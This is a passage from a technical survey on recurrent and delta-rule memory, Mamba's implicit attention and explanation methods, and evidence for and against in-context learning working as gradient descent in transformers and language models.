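On Wikipedia text, a model with about 90 million parameters had a perplexity of 33.0 with the additive rule, 31.5 with the delta rule and 29.6 with softmax attention. When the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next, the additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta model's fell to 29.4. Transformer-XL, which keeps a window of past vectors, scored 65.5 with a memory of the same size and needed 8 to 16 times as much memory to match the delta model.

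### Copying long texts

A recurrent network with a fixed-size state can copy only a limited number of strings, whatever its update rule. There are Dᴸ strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, but a network whose state can take only M values can distinguish at most M of them. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) therefore concludes that the network's error rate at copying random strings exceeds 1 − M/Dᴸ. A transformer avoids this limit because its store of keys and values grows with the text. The paper also constructs a two-layer transformer that copies by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and repeating what came next, much like an induction head that matches several tokens.

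Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, a recurrent design, at about 160 million parameters each. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. When they trained both on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' declined gradually. A transformer with a position scheme taken from the construction was nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. It began to fail when the string contained repeated runs of five or more letters, which suggests it had learned to match about five letters at a time.

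These failures do not directly confirm the theorem. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 44 32-bit numbers, and the states of such models are much larger. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have enough room for a text and still not learn to store it. Interference between keys, as in Schlag and colleagues' test, could be one reason, but Jelassi and colleagues did not test this.

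Two lookup tasks give better evidence that memory is the problem. In both, the model has to find a short sequence in a longer text and report what follows it. When the sequence came after the text, Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training. When the sequence came first, Mamba's accuracy did not fall at greater lengths, and it was higher than that of some transformers. The tasks are almost the same, but when the sequence comes first, the model can ignore everything that does not match it.

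The gap also appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters found numbers in a phone book of at least 70 entries more reliably than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting text, so comparing perplexity alone would have missed the gap. On a question-answering test, the largest Mamba and Pythia models did about equally well on short passages, but Mamba got worse faster as passages grew longer.

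### Delta-rule and hybrid models since 2025

Many newer recurrent designs keep the same memory and change how they update it. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) expresses several of them as fast-weight networks. Leaving out φ and the division, they compare as follows:

| Model | What happens to the old memory | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | stays as it is | vkᵀ |
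| RetNet | shrinks by a fixed factor | vkᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | shrinks by a factor computed from the token | vkᵀ |
| Gated Linear Attention | parts shrink by different computed factors | vkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | stays as it is | β(v − Sk)kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | shrinks by a factor computed from the token | β(v − Sk)kᵀ |

For Gated DeltaNet, S in the last column is the memory after fading. The model combines fading, which makes room by weakening everything in the memory at once, with the delta rule, which changes only what the memory returns for keys that overlap with the new one. The details of the rule matter, since a network that used Oja's rule, another classical learning rule, did worse than DeltaNet on some tasks.

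Jelassi and colleagues recommended giving recurrent models an attention-like way to look back at the text. Leading open models such as the Qwen3.5 family now combine Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention. In such hybrids, the softmax layers seem to perform the lookups, as we would expect from the memory limit.

So the delta rule has gone from a small experiment to a widely used component, but it hasn't replaced softmax attention. A better update rule changes which associations the network loses, but a fixed-size state still can't store arbitrarily many.

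### State-space models as masked attention

Mamba comes from a different tradition. State-space models, which engineers use to describe systems that change over time, update a hidden state h by a linear rule. For a single input number xₜ per step, the rule is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can retain some inputs and ignore others. Substituting each state into the next gives

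yₜ = Σₛ Cₜ·(Aₜ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁ Bₛ) xₛ

This is a weighted sum of past inputs, in which C corresponds to the query, B to the key and x to the value. The matrices A reduce the influence of older tokens.

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) shows when the two families coincide. If A is a single number aₜ at each step, the weight on token s becomes (aₜ ⋯ aₛ₊₁)(Cₜ·Bₛ) (*Visual Mamba*, 2024). This is linear attention with a mask that fades with distance. If every a is 1, it is plain linear attention. In the two-key example with a = 0.5, the first token's contribution has halved by the time the second arrives, so the memory is (1, 4) and the query (1, 0) returns 1. In the original Mamba, each part of the state fades at its own rate, so the weights do not separate into one score and one mask.

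Dao and Gu describe both forms through semiseparable matrices. In the matrix of all weights, any block that connects earlier inputs to later outputs has a rank no larger than the number of entries in the state, because everything earlier tokens contribute has to pass through the state. This is another form of the memory limit. Softmax attention has no such restriction. The equivalence also led to Mamba-2, whose core layer runs 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's.

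### Attention maps for Mamba

If Mamba computes weighted sums of past tokens, methods that rely on attention weights might work on it too. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, compute the weight

αₜₛ = Cₜ·(Aₜ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁ Bₛ)

for every pair of tokens, in each of the hundreds of channels that Mamba runs in parallel. They then average over channels and apply attention rollout. Another version, Mamba-Attribution, also uses gradients, so that the map shows what supported a particular answer.

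Unlike softmax attention weights, these weights can be negative, need not sum to one, and depend on all the tokens in between. Ali and colleagues prove that one Mamba channel can express any function that a single attention head can, but their proof omits the head's softmax. They also show that a single attention head working with single numbers cannot count how many consecutive ones precede each position. A recurrence can, by setting a to 0 whenever the input is zero to reset the count.

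To test the maps, Ali and colleagues blacked out parts of images in order of their scores. With rollout, a Mamba image classifier had an average accuracy of 18.8% when the most important parts were blacked out first and 41.9% when the least important were. A transformer of similar size had 20.6% and 43.5%. With the gradient-based methods, the figures were 16.6% and 39.6% for Mamba, and 15.4% and 48.1% for the transformer. Mamba's maps are therefore roughly as informative as the transformer's with rollout, but less informative with the gradient-based methods. Ali and colleagues caution that one can't tell from these numbers which model is easier to explain, since Mamba may just be more sensitive to black patches.

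Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, supplied an independent comparison with other methods. Their score also contrasts the two orders of removal, but tracks the model's output for the predicted class instead of its accuracy. The results for a Mamba image classifier on ImageNet were as follows:

| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random order | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.018 |
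| Integrated Gradients | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |

The attention maps clearly contain information about what the model uses, and they beat the methods based only on gradients. But MambaLRP did far better. It passes relevance backwards from the model's output through each layer, keeping the total constant. On text, the attention-based methods also usually beat the gradient-based ones, and MambaLRP again came first.

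Part of MambaLRP's success comes from the same algebra. To pass relevance through the state-space layer, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat A, B and C as constants, which turns the layer into a fixed weighted sum whose weights are the hidden attention weights. Without this step, the ImageNet score fell from 4.715 to 0.144, a much larger drop than when they removed either of their other two rules for Mamba's components. Writing the layer as a weighted sum therefore seems useful, but reading the weights as a map of importance leaves out much of what happens in the rest of the network.

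The earlier attention maps for Mamba covered only its state-space layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) builds a matrix for nearly the whole Mamba block, including its gate and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. The paper reports more accurate explanations than the earlier maps gave, and derives similar matrices for other recurrent models such as RWKV and Griffin. However, the matrix can include the nonlinear parts only if they are treated as multipliers computed from the input. As with frozen attention in path expansion, it then shows how much each token contributed on a given input, but not why the multipliers had those values.

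Researchers have begun to use the idea outside language, as in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), but *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) finds that few studies have thoroughly examined explanations for Mamba.

The smoothing view has mainly been a source of new designs, and the only evidence for it in trained language models is suggestive and comes from prompts. The recurrent view does better, since the interference result passes the prediction test, the delta rule passes the intervention test, and the hidden attention maps narrowly pass the tool test because a stronger method relies on the same rewriting. None of this work has yet given safety teams a new finding about how models behave.

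## In-context learning as gradient descent in small trained models

A network with the delta rule takes one gradient step per token because its designers built that step in. Ordinary attention layers may learn to do something similar. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that trained transformers learn from the examples in a prompt by running gradient descent on them, while the model's own weights stay fixed. This is almost exactly right for a single linear attention layer trained on small regression problems, although such a layer could do little else. Deeper models learn faster methods, and "gradient descent" is less clearly the right name for them.

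### One gradient step from zero

Suppose a prompt contains inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and we want to predict the label of a new input q with a linear model w·q. The squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size η. If w starts at zero, each bracket is just −yᵢ, so one step gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

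and the prediction is

w·q = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

This is linear attention scaled by η, with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and the new input as the query. In the two-key example, w is (2η, 4η), and the prediction for the query (1,0) is 2η. With η = 1, the prediction is 2, the label of the matching example.

When gradient descent starts from zero weights, every prediction is zero and each error is just the label, so the first step only adds up the inputs, weighted by their labels. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), whose regression problems several later studies adopted, uses essentially the same estimate as a simple baseline and describes it as averaging yᵢxᵢ. Gradient descent differs from such an average only from the second step on, when it uses the errors left by the first.

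### The dual form of a trained layer

The same algebra applies to ordinary training, because a linear layer trained by gradient descent is an outer-product memory of its training inputs. Its output for a new input q is

Wq = W₀q + Σ eₜ(xₜ·q)

where W₀ holds the starting weights and eₜ is the error signal for the input xₜ at training step t, with the step size and sign included. Irie and colleagues call this the dual form. It is exact however long training lasts, because each eₜ records the error at that moment.

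To trace predictions to training examples, Irie and colleagues recorded the inputs to each layer of a small classifier of handwritten digits during training, which gave 384,000 examples per layer. For each test image, they added up the attention weights xₜ·q of the training examples for each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the highest total matched the model's answer for 84.7% of the images it classified correctly. For the images it got wrong, that digit matched the model's answer 60.1% of the time and the true digit only 20.6% of the time, so the totals reflect the model's answer more than the correct one.

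The dual form also helped explain forgetting. After further training on pictures of clothes, the classifier's accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case it read a 1 as a 3, and the image had strong attention weights on pictures of dresses, which share the label 3. In a small language model, a sentence about a warship had strong attention weights on training passages about other warships. However, researchers can't use the method if the inputs weren't recorded during training. The attention weights also leave out the error signals, which determine what each example contributes to the output.

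### Training a layer on regression problems

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on problems that each had its own random weight vector w. In most experiments, a prompt held ten inputs xᵢ with ten entries each, their noiseless labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and a new input whose label the model had to predict. Each token combined an input with its label, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the new input's token had a zero in place of the label. The model saw new problems at every training step, so it couldn't memorise the answers.

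In their constructed layer, the query and key matrices pick out the input part of each token, and the value matrix picks out the label with its sign reversed. Starting from w = 0, the layer changes every label by

yⱼ ← yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ,  with Δw = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where N is the number of examples. The layer never stores w. Instead, each label shrinks to the error that remains after the step. In the two-key example with η/N = 0.5, Δw is (1, 2), so the labels change from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and the query's entry changes from 0 to −1. Reversing the sign gives a prediction of 1. A second layer applies the same rule to the remaining errors and moves the prediction to 1.5, closer to the correct answer of 2.

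The group compared a trained layer with one gradient step of the best size on 10,000 new problems, using three measures:

- **Loss:** this is weak evidence, because two methods can be equally wrong in different ways. If the right answer is 2, predictions of 1 and 3 have the same squared error.
- **Predictions:** agreement here is better evidence, but it covers only the queries tested.
- **Sensitivity to the query:** this is the derivative of the prediction with respect to q. In a linear model the prediction is w·q, so the derivative is w itself. If two methods have the same w for a prompt, they agree on every possible query.

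The trained layer and gradient descent agreed closely on all three. An identical w doesn't show how the layer arrived at it, so the group also compared the weights, as described earlier. They then applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. When they reduced the step size of both methods by a quarter, the loss fell in the same way for both over 50 repetitions. The match broke down when they trained the layer on very few distinct problems.

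### What one linear layer can compute

The obvious objection is that a single linear attention layer could hardly compute anything else, and this is largely correct. In such a layer, the examples affect the prediction only through three sums: Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, Σ yᵢxᵢ and Σ yᵢ². If all the labels change sign, the right prediction changes sign too, but only Σ yᵢxᵢ does the same. When w and −w are equally likely, the other two sums can only add error. The best possible prediction therefore has the form

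(A Σ yᵢxᵢ)·q

for some fixed matrix A. This is a preconditioned gradient step, in which A can give each direction its own step size. If the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, there is no reason to treat one direction differently from another, and A reduces to the single number η.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that such a step is the best a single linear layer can do, and calculated its size. They assumed Gaussian inputs, true weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, and no noise. In a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ, the best step size is

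1 / ((n + 1)λᵢ + Σₖ λₖ)

where n is the number of examples and the sum runs over all directions. For ten examples with ten entries of variance 1, this is 1/21. One can work out that this step still leaves 11/21, or 52%, of the squared error of always predicting zero. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, would make no error at all, because ten noiseless examples determine w exactly.

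*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves a similar result for noisy labels. Every optimal layer takes one plain gradient step if the inputs come from a standard Gaussian, and a preconditioned step if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma report that *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) also proves that training by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent, reaches the optimum.

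Mahankali and colleagues also considered labels generated by a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, probably because it can't use more complex structure in the labels. A one-layer match is therefore poor evidence that transformers tend to implement gradient descent rather than other learning methods, although it does show that training found the constructed weights. Models with more layers are a better test because they can implement more algorithms.

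### GD++ in deeper models

When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper linear models, these generally outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a modified algorithm that the group calls GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γCxⱼ,  with C = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Adding a third input, (0.6, 0.8), with label 4.4 to the two-key example shows why this helps. The weights w = (2, 4) fit all three examples. The matrix C now has an eigenvalue of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an eigenvalue of 1 at right angles to it. A gradient step removes a share ηλ of the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ. With η = 0.5, it removes all of the error in the first direction but only half the error in the second.

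GD++ changes each eigenvalue from λ to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.23, both eigenvalues become about 0.59, so the same step size suits both directions. Von Oswald and colleagues measured γ in trained two-layer models and found it close to, but slightly below, the value that should best even out the eigenvalues. This supports their explanation, because the training objective has no term for eigenvalues.

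The match becomes looser with depth. For a two-layer model that uses the same weights twice, GD++ needs only one η and one γ, and averaging the model's weights with the constructed ones did not hurt performance. A five-layer model with separate weights needs an η and a γ for each layer, so GD++ has ten free parameters. After the group tuned these on the regression problems, GD++ behaved almost exactly like the transformer. But averaging the weights, after the same simple rescaling as before, generally increased the loss. The evidence therefore shows more about what the five-layer model computes than about how it does so.

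The theory for deeper models is also weaker. Ahn and colleagues proved that certain preconditioned algorithms, including GD++ when all directions have equal variance, correspond to critical points of the training loss, where the loss is flat. Training could stop at such a point, but better solutions may exist elsewhere. Their proofs also restrict the form of the weights. In experiments under these restrictions, with unequal variances across directions, three-layer models approached the predicted weights and their loss fell almost to zero. The trained matrices stayed far from those of plain gradient descent.

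### Ridge regression and Newton's method

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained standard transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers on similar problems. Their best model, with 16 layers, made almost the same predictions as least squares. When the labels were noisy, it instead matched ridge regression, which shrinks the weights:

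w = (C + ρI)⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ

According to probability theory, the best ρ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. When Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, the ρ that best described the transformer always matched this ratio.

In the two-key example, C is the identity matrix, so ridge regression gives (2, 4)/(1 + ρ). One gradient step with η = 1/(1 + ρ) gives the same answer. The methods differ only when the inputs overlap. With the third input added and ρ = 1, ridge regression recovers two thirds of w in one direction and half in the other, while a gradient step with η = 1/3 recovers two thirds and one third.

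The best-fitting method depended on the model's depth. One gradient step fitted one-layer models best, though not well. Ridge regression fitted models with two to four layers best, and least squares fitted those with eight or more. But many procedures can compute a least-squares or ridge regression solution, so these fits don't show which procedure a model uses. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from a model's internal vectors. The probes could recover Σ yᵢxᵢ around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, in the expected order. However, nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, so the model doesn't store these quantities in the simple form used in the researchers' own constructions.

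Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that trained transformers work more like Newton's method than like gradient descent. The version they use repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of C:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖCMₖ,  wₖ = Mₖ Σ yᵢxᵢ

Multiplying out gives I − Mₖ₊₁C = (I − MₖC)², so each iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining share of the error, whereas each step of gradient descent multiplies it by a constant. If 90% of the error in some direction remains after the first step, gradient descent needs 44 steps in total to bring it below 1%. Starting from the same 90%, Newton's method needs six more iterations, which leave 81%, 66%, 43%, 19%, 3% and 0.1%.

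### Comparing error layer by layer

All these algorithms eventually reach the same answer, but we can distinguish them by their errors at earlier layers. If each layer performs a fixed number of steps, gradient descent with a fixed step size produces a roughly straight line on a plot of log error against layer, at least once the slowest direction dominates. Newton's method produces a curve that falls ever more steeply.

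To measure this, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. They then froze the model and trained a new output layer at each depth to see how good a prediction could be read off there. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to make the same progress, with some layers matching hundreds of gradient descent steps. The predictions from the last few layers were already close to those of least squares.

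They also gave half the directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but Newton's method still matched the transformer with 21 iterations. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't have compensated by learning one fixed matrix A, the way the single layers in the optimality proofs do.

The LSTM, an older recurrent network, shows why comparing final errors would not have been enough. Its error was similar to that of five Newton iterations, but it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Newton's method fits both equally well, so the two clearly worked differently.

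BFGS, a related algorithm, fitted similarly, so Fu and colleagues don't claim that transformers run this exact version of Newton's method. They constructed a transformer that performs Newton's method, but it needs one layer per iteration and has no softmax. A trained layer makes as much progress as three iterations, so it can't be following that construction. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction, in which two layers of linear attention perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix.

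The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it looks. After k plain gradient steps, the answer involves powers of C only up to about k, while Newton's method roughly doubles the highest power at each iteration. GD++ replaces C with C(I − γC)², which contains C³, so the highest power triples with every layer. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's method. The curves rule out plain gradient descent at one or a few steps per layer, but they don't show which of the faster methods a model uses. The newly trained output layers may also pick up information that the model's own later layers ignore.

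### Sequence models and the mesa-layer

In the regression experiments, the model receives labelled examples in a convenient format, whereas a language model only learns to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language modelling by training models to continue sequences of vectors. In the simplest task, each vector depends linearly on the one before, and the model has to work out the rule for each new sequence.

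Gradient descent on such a sequence needs pairs of consecutive vectors, so the theory predicts that an early layer should copy each vector to the position of the next. Trained models did this in the first attention layer, and a probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly. The copying is like that done by the previous-token head that feeds an induction head. When each vector revealed only part of the system's state, the first layer copied in several earlier vectors, as the theory also predicts.

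When given ready-made pairs, a single linear layer again learned almost exactly one gradient step. For deeper linear models, the group found a formula with 16 numbers per head in each layer instead of 3,200, but found it hard to interpret. Probes indirectly supported a GD++-like process, since both the predictions and the inputs' conditioning (how close the eigenvalues are in size) improved from layer to layer.

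When the group gave the sequence models ordinary regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the error rose before it fell as more examples arrived. The rise came from the copying layer, which joins every two neighbours and so creates false pairs, such as y₁ and x₂, alongside the real ones. Least squares on the same pairs showed the same initial rise. Language models sometimes show this pattern too, and false pairs are one possible cause.

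The group also designed a new attention layer, the mesa-layer, which solves a ridge regression problem at every token instead of taking one step towards the solution:

output = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + ρI)⁻¹ q

The first bracket is the outer-product memory, and the second corrects for overlap between keys. With the three inputs used above, linear attention returns 4.64 for the query (1,0), because the third key interferes. The mesa-layer returns almost exactly 2 if ρ is very small. The mesa-layer can update its inverse as each token arrives, so its memory doesn't grow with the text. But it has to process tokens one after another, which makes training slow on current hardware.

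If standard transformers spend several layers approximating least squares, a single layer that solves the problem directly should be able to replace them. A two-layer model, with one softmax layer for copying and one such direct solver, called a mesa-layer, did better than a seven-layer softmax transformer on all three kinds of sequence tested. The theory led to a successful design, but the result is weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, because the group built the tasks around systems for which least squares is a very good method. A layer that performs least squares would do well on these tasks even if ordinary transformers do something else.

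### Softmax attention as a kernel gradient step

The exact results so far leave out the softmax. In the original regression experiments, a single softmax head could not match one gradient step, but two heads came much closer. If the scores sᵢ are small, the softmax weights are approximately (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/N, where s̄ is the average score. A second head with opposite scores has weights of about (1 − sᵢ + s̄)/N. Subtracting the second head's weights from the first's cancels the constant and leaves approximately linear attention when s̄ is small. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar cancellation in the trained weights, though the two heads still did slightly worse than gradient descent. Layer normalisation also weakened the match.

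A gradient step can also be nonlinear in the inputs. Instead of adjusting a weight vector, kernel gradient descent adjusts a whole function f:

f(q) ← f(q) + η Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, q)

Starting from f = 0, one kernel gradient step gives f(q) = η Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, q). If K is the exponential of the dot product, the sum is the softmax attention output before division by the total weight. In the two-key example, the sum is 2e + 4 = 9.44, and dividing it by the total weight, e + 1 = 3.72, gives the attention output, 2.54. The division acts like a step size of 1/3.72 = 0.27. For the longer query (5,0), the step size would be 0.0067. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size for every query, so softmax attention is exactly a kernel gradient step only if the total weight doesn't depend on the query.

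With this caveat, twicing attention, described in the previous section, is the second step of the same procedure and acts on the errors remaining after the first.

Feed-forward layers offer another way to learn nonlinear functions. If a feed-forward layer turns each input x into features m(x), a linear attention layer after it can take a gradient step on those features, which corresponds to the kernel m(x)·m(q) for a query q. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with ten known points each. The trained transformer behaved much like a feed-forward network whose output layer had received one gradient step.

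Trained softmax layers seem to use a nonlinear kernel for some tasks but not others. In the sequence models, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. This hardly changed the loss when the vectors had enough entries, except in the first layer, where copying needs a sharp softmax. The denoising layers that Smart and colleagues trained in 2025 used the nonlinearity when the data were clustered, but there the gradient step moves the query instead of fitting a function to labelled examples.

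The gradient-descent view passes the prediction test because of the copying layer, which is better evidence than the one-layer match. It passes the tool test because of the dual form and the intervention test because of the mesa-layer, though both results come from small models. Its result on the safety test depends on whether language models learn from their prompts in the same way.

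## In-context learning as gradient descent in language models

Language models can pick up many tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that they do so by a kind of internal fine-tuning. This claim is stronger than the one about small models trained specifically on regression, because the gradient step would adjust the language model itself rather than a line fitted to the examples. Later tests have mostly gone against the stronger claim. The evidence better fits the idea that a model uses the examples to work out which task it faces, and then relies largely on what it already knows.

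### From linear attention to GPT

Take a prompt that contains labelled examples followed by a question. The last token attends to the example tokens and to the rest of the question. Without the softmax, its attention output is a plain sum that splits into two parts:

(Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q + (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Here j runs over the question's tokens and i over the example tokens. The layer would use the first matrix even if the prompt had no examples. Dai and colleagues treat the second matrix as an update to the first, because gradient descent also changes a weight matrix by adding outer products. They call the example tokens' values "meta-gradients".

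This is the same outer-product identity, so it holds for an untrained model and for any text, with or without examples. The derivation also does not show that the values behave like the error signals in gradient descent. They do in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, but only because of a particular choice of weights.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way. With the softmax, attention to the examples takes weight away from the question. For instance, a single question token with a score of 0 gets all the attention when it is alone, but adding two example tokens with scores of 1 and 0 reduces its share to 21%. The softmax also means that no single update matrix works for all queries. Before the softmax divides by the total, *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) splits the examples' contribution exactly into a fixed vector and an outer-product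 memory, but the memory still changes with the query.

### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

The algebra alone can't show what trained models do, so Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. These included judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic. For each task, they compared a model that had up to 32 examples in its prompt with a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt. These restrictions made the two procedures more alike from the start.

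| What they compared | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention scores within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of example tokens by attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The scores beat their baselines, but random changes are an easy baseline to beat. Any two changes that push a model towards correct answers will probably have something in common, whatever produced them.

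With examples in the prompt, the 1.3B model also correctly answered 86% of the questions it otherwise got right only after fine-tuning, and the 2.7B model answered 89%. However, prompting raised accuracy far more than this kind of fine-tuning did. On one set of film reviews, for example, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt.

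Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent is often run with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates, so they added to the attention output a sum of earlier value vectors, weighted toward recent ones. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 on texts of 1,024 tokens and raised average accuracy on six prompted tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They point out that the change strengthens the influence of recent tokens, which earlier work had found helpful. The gain can therefore be explained without gradient descent.

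### Untrained models score as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the first measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled all attention outputs to length one before subtracting them, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is z, and two random changes r and r′ each have three times its squared length. In a space with many dimensions, r, r′ and z are nearly at right angles, so each changed output is about twice as long as z. After rescaling, the two differences are

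(r − z) / 2‖z‖  and  (r′ − z) / 2‖z‖

Both contain −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of 1/4. Pure noise can therefore score higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the 1.3B model's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The second measure compared the attention scores themselves, so two models that had both barely changed would look alike. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead. They then repeated both measurements on models that cannot learn from prompts because most or all of their weights are random. Averaging their results over five tasks gives:

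| Model | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and layer normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The untrained model did as well as the trained one on the similarity of attention outputs, so this similarity can't be evidence of a learned ability. The trained model did better on attention scores, but most of its lead comes from a single sentiment task.

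Deutch and colleagues also note that information flows differently in prompting and fine-tuning. When a model processes a prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, a layer's update also depends on the layers above it, because the error signal passes backwards from the output. They tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and is updated using only that prediction's error. This raised the similarity to prompting from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. These similarities are still low, and part of the gain may come from larger updates.

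Deutch and colleagues tested one model and one specific hypothesis, in which every layer makes a matching step. They stress that their work doesn't refute the regression results, which concern the gradient of a small function fitted to the prompt.

### The order of the examples

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the order of the examples matters for language models but can't matter for gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages the gradients. When they gave LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, eight news examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied with the order.

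Deutch and colleagues reply that training on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done, easily avoids this problem. But Shen and colleagues had also tested SGD and Adam, two common training methods that can depend on the order of examples, and found prompting significantly more sensitive to order than either. The reply therefore answers the logical objection but doesn't establish that prompting matches training. How sensitive such training is to order also depends on its step size, so other settings might come closer.

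Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples for 200 passes, changing either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. They compared the ten most likely next tokens after fine-tuning with those after prompting. Predictions from prompts with differently ordered examples overlapped more with each other than with those of any fine-tuned model. But fine-tuned models that differed in step size and length of training also mostly had little overlap with each other. Low overlap with prompting is therefore weak evidence against the equivalence, because fine-tuning has no single result for prompting to match.

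Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news task, its accuracy rose from 42% with 8 examples to 69% with 512, and Shen and colleagues describe the latter figure as comparable to prompting with a few examples. They suggest that a prompted model recognises the task and uses what it already knows. The training setup may explain part of the gap, though. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 16 examples of simple word and number tasks, choosing the settings on separate examples. Their four fine-tuning methods averaged 86.5% to 88.2%, compared with 89.3% for prompting.

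Shen and colleagues also make a less convincing argument, based on sparsity. They calculate that von Oswald and colleagues' construction, at LLaMA's size, would have query and key matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, and they find no such sparsity in LLaMA. But the entries of these matrices are partly arbitrary, as path expansion showed, and much denser matrices can produce the same attention scores.

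### A prompt as a rank-one change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that keeps the softmax. Let a be the attention output for a question token when the prompt contains nothing else, and a + δ the output when the examples come first. Let W be the first matrix of the feed-forward layer that reads this output. Then

W(a + δ) = (W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²)a

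The layer responds to the examples exactly as it would respond without them if its weights had changed by a rank-one matrix. The proof takes two lines:

(W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²)a = Wa + Wδ(aᵀa)/‖a‖²

= Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

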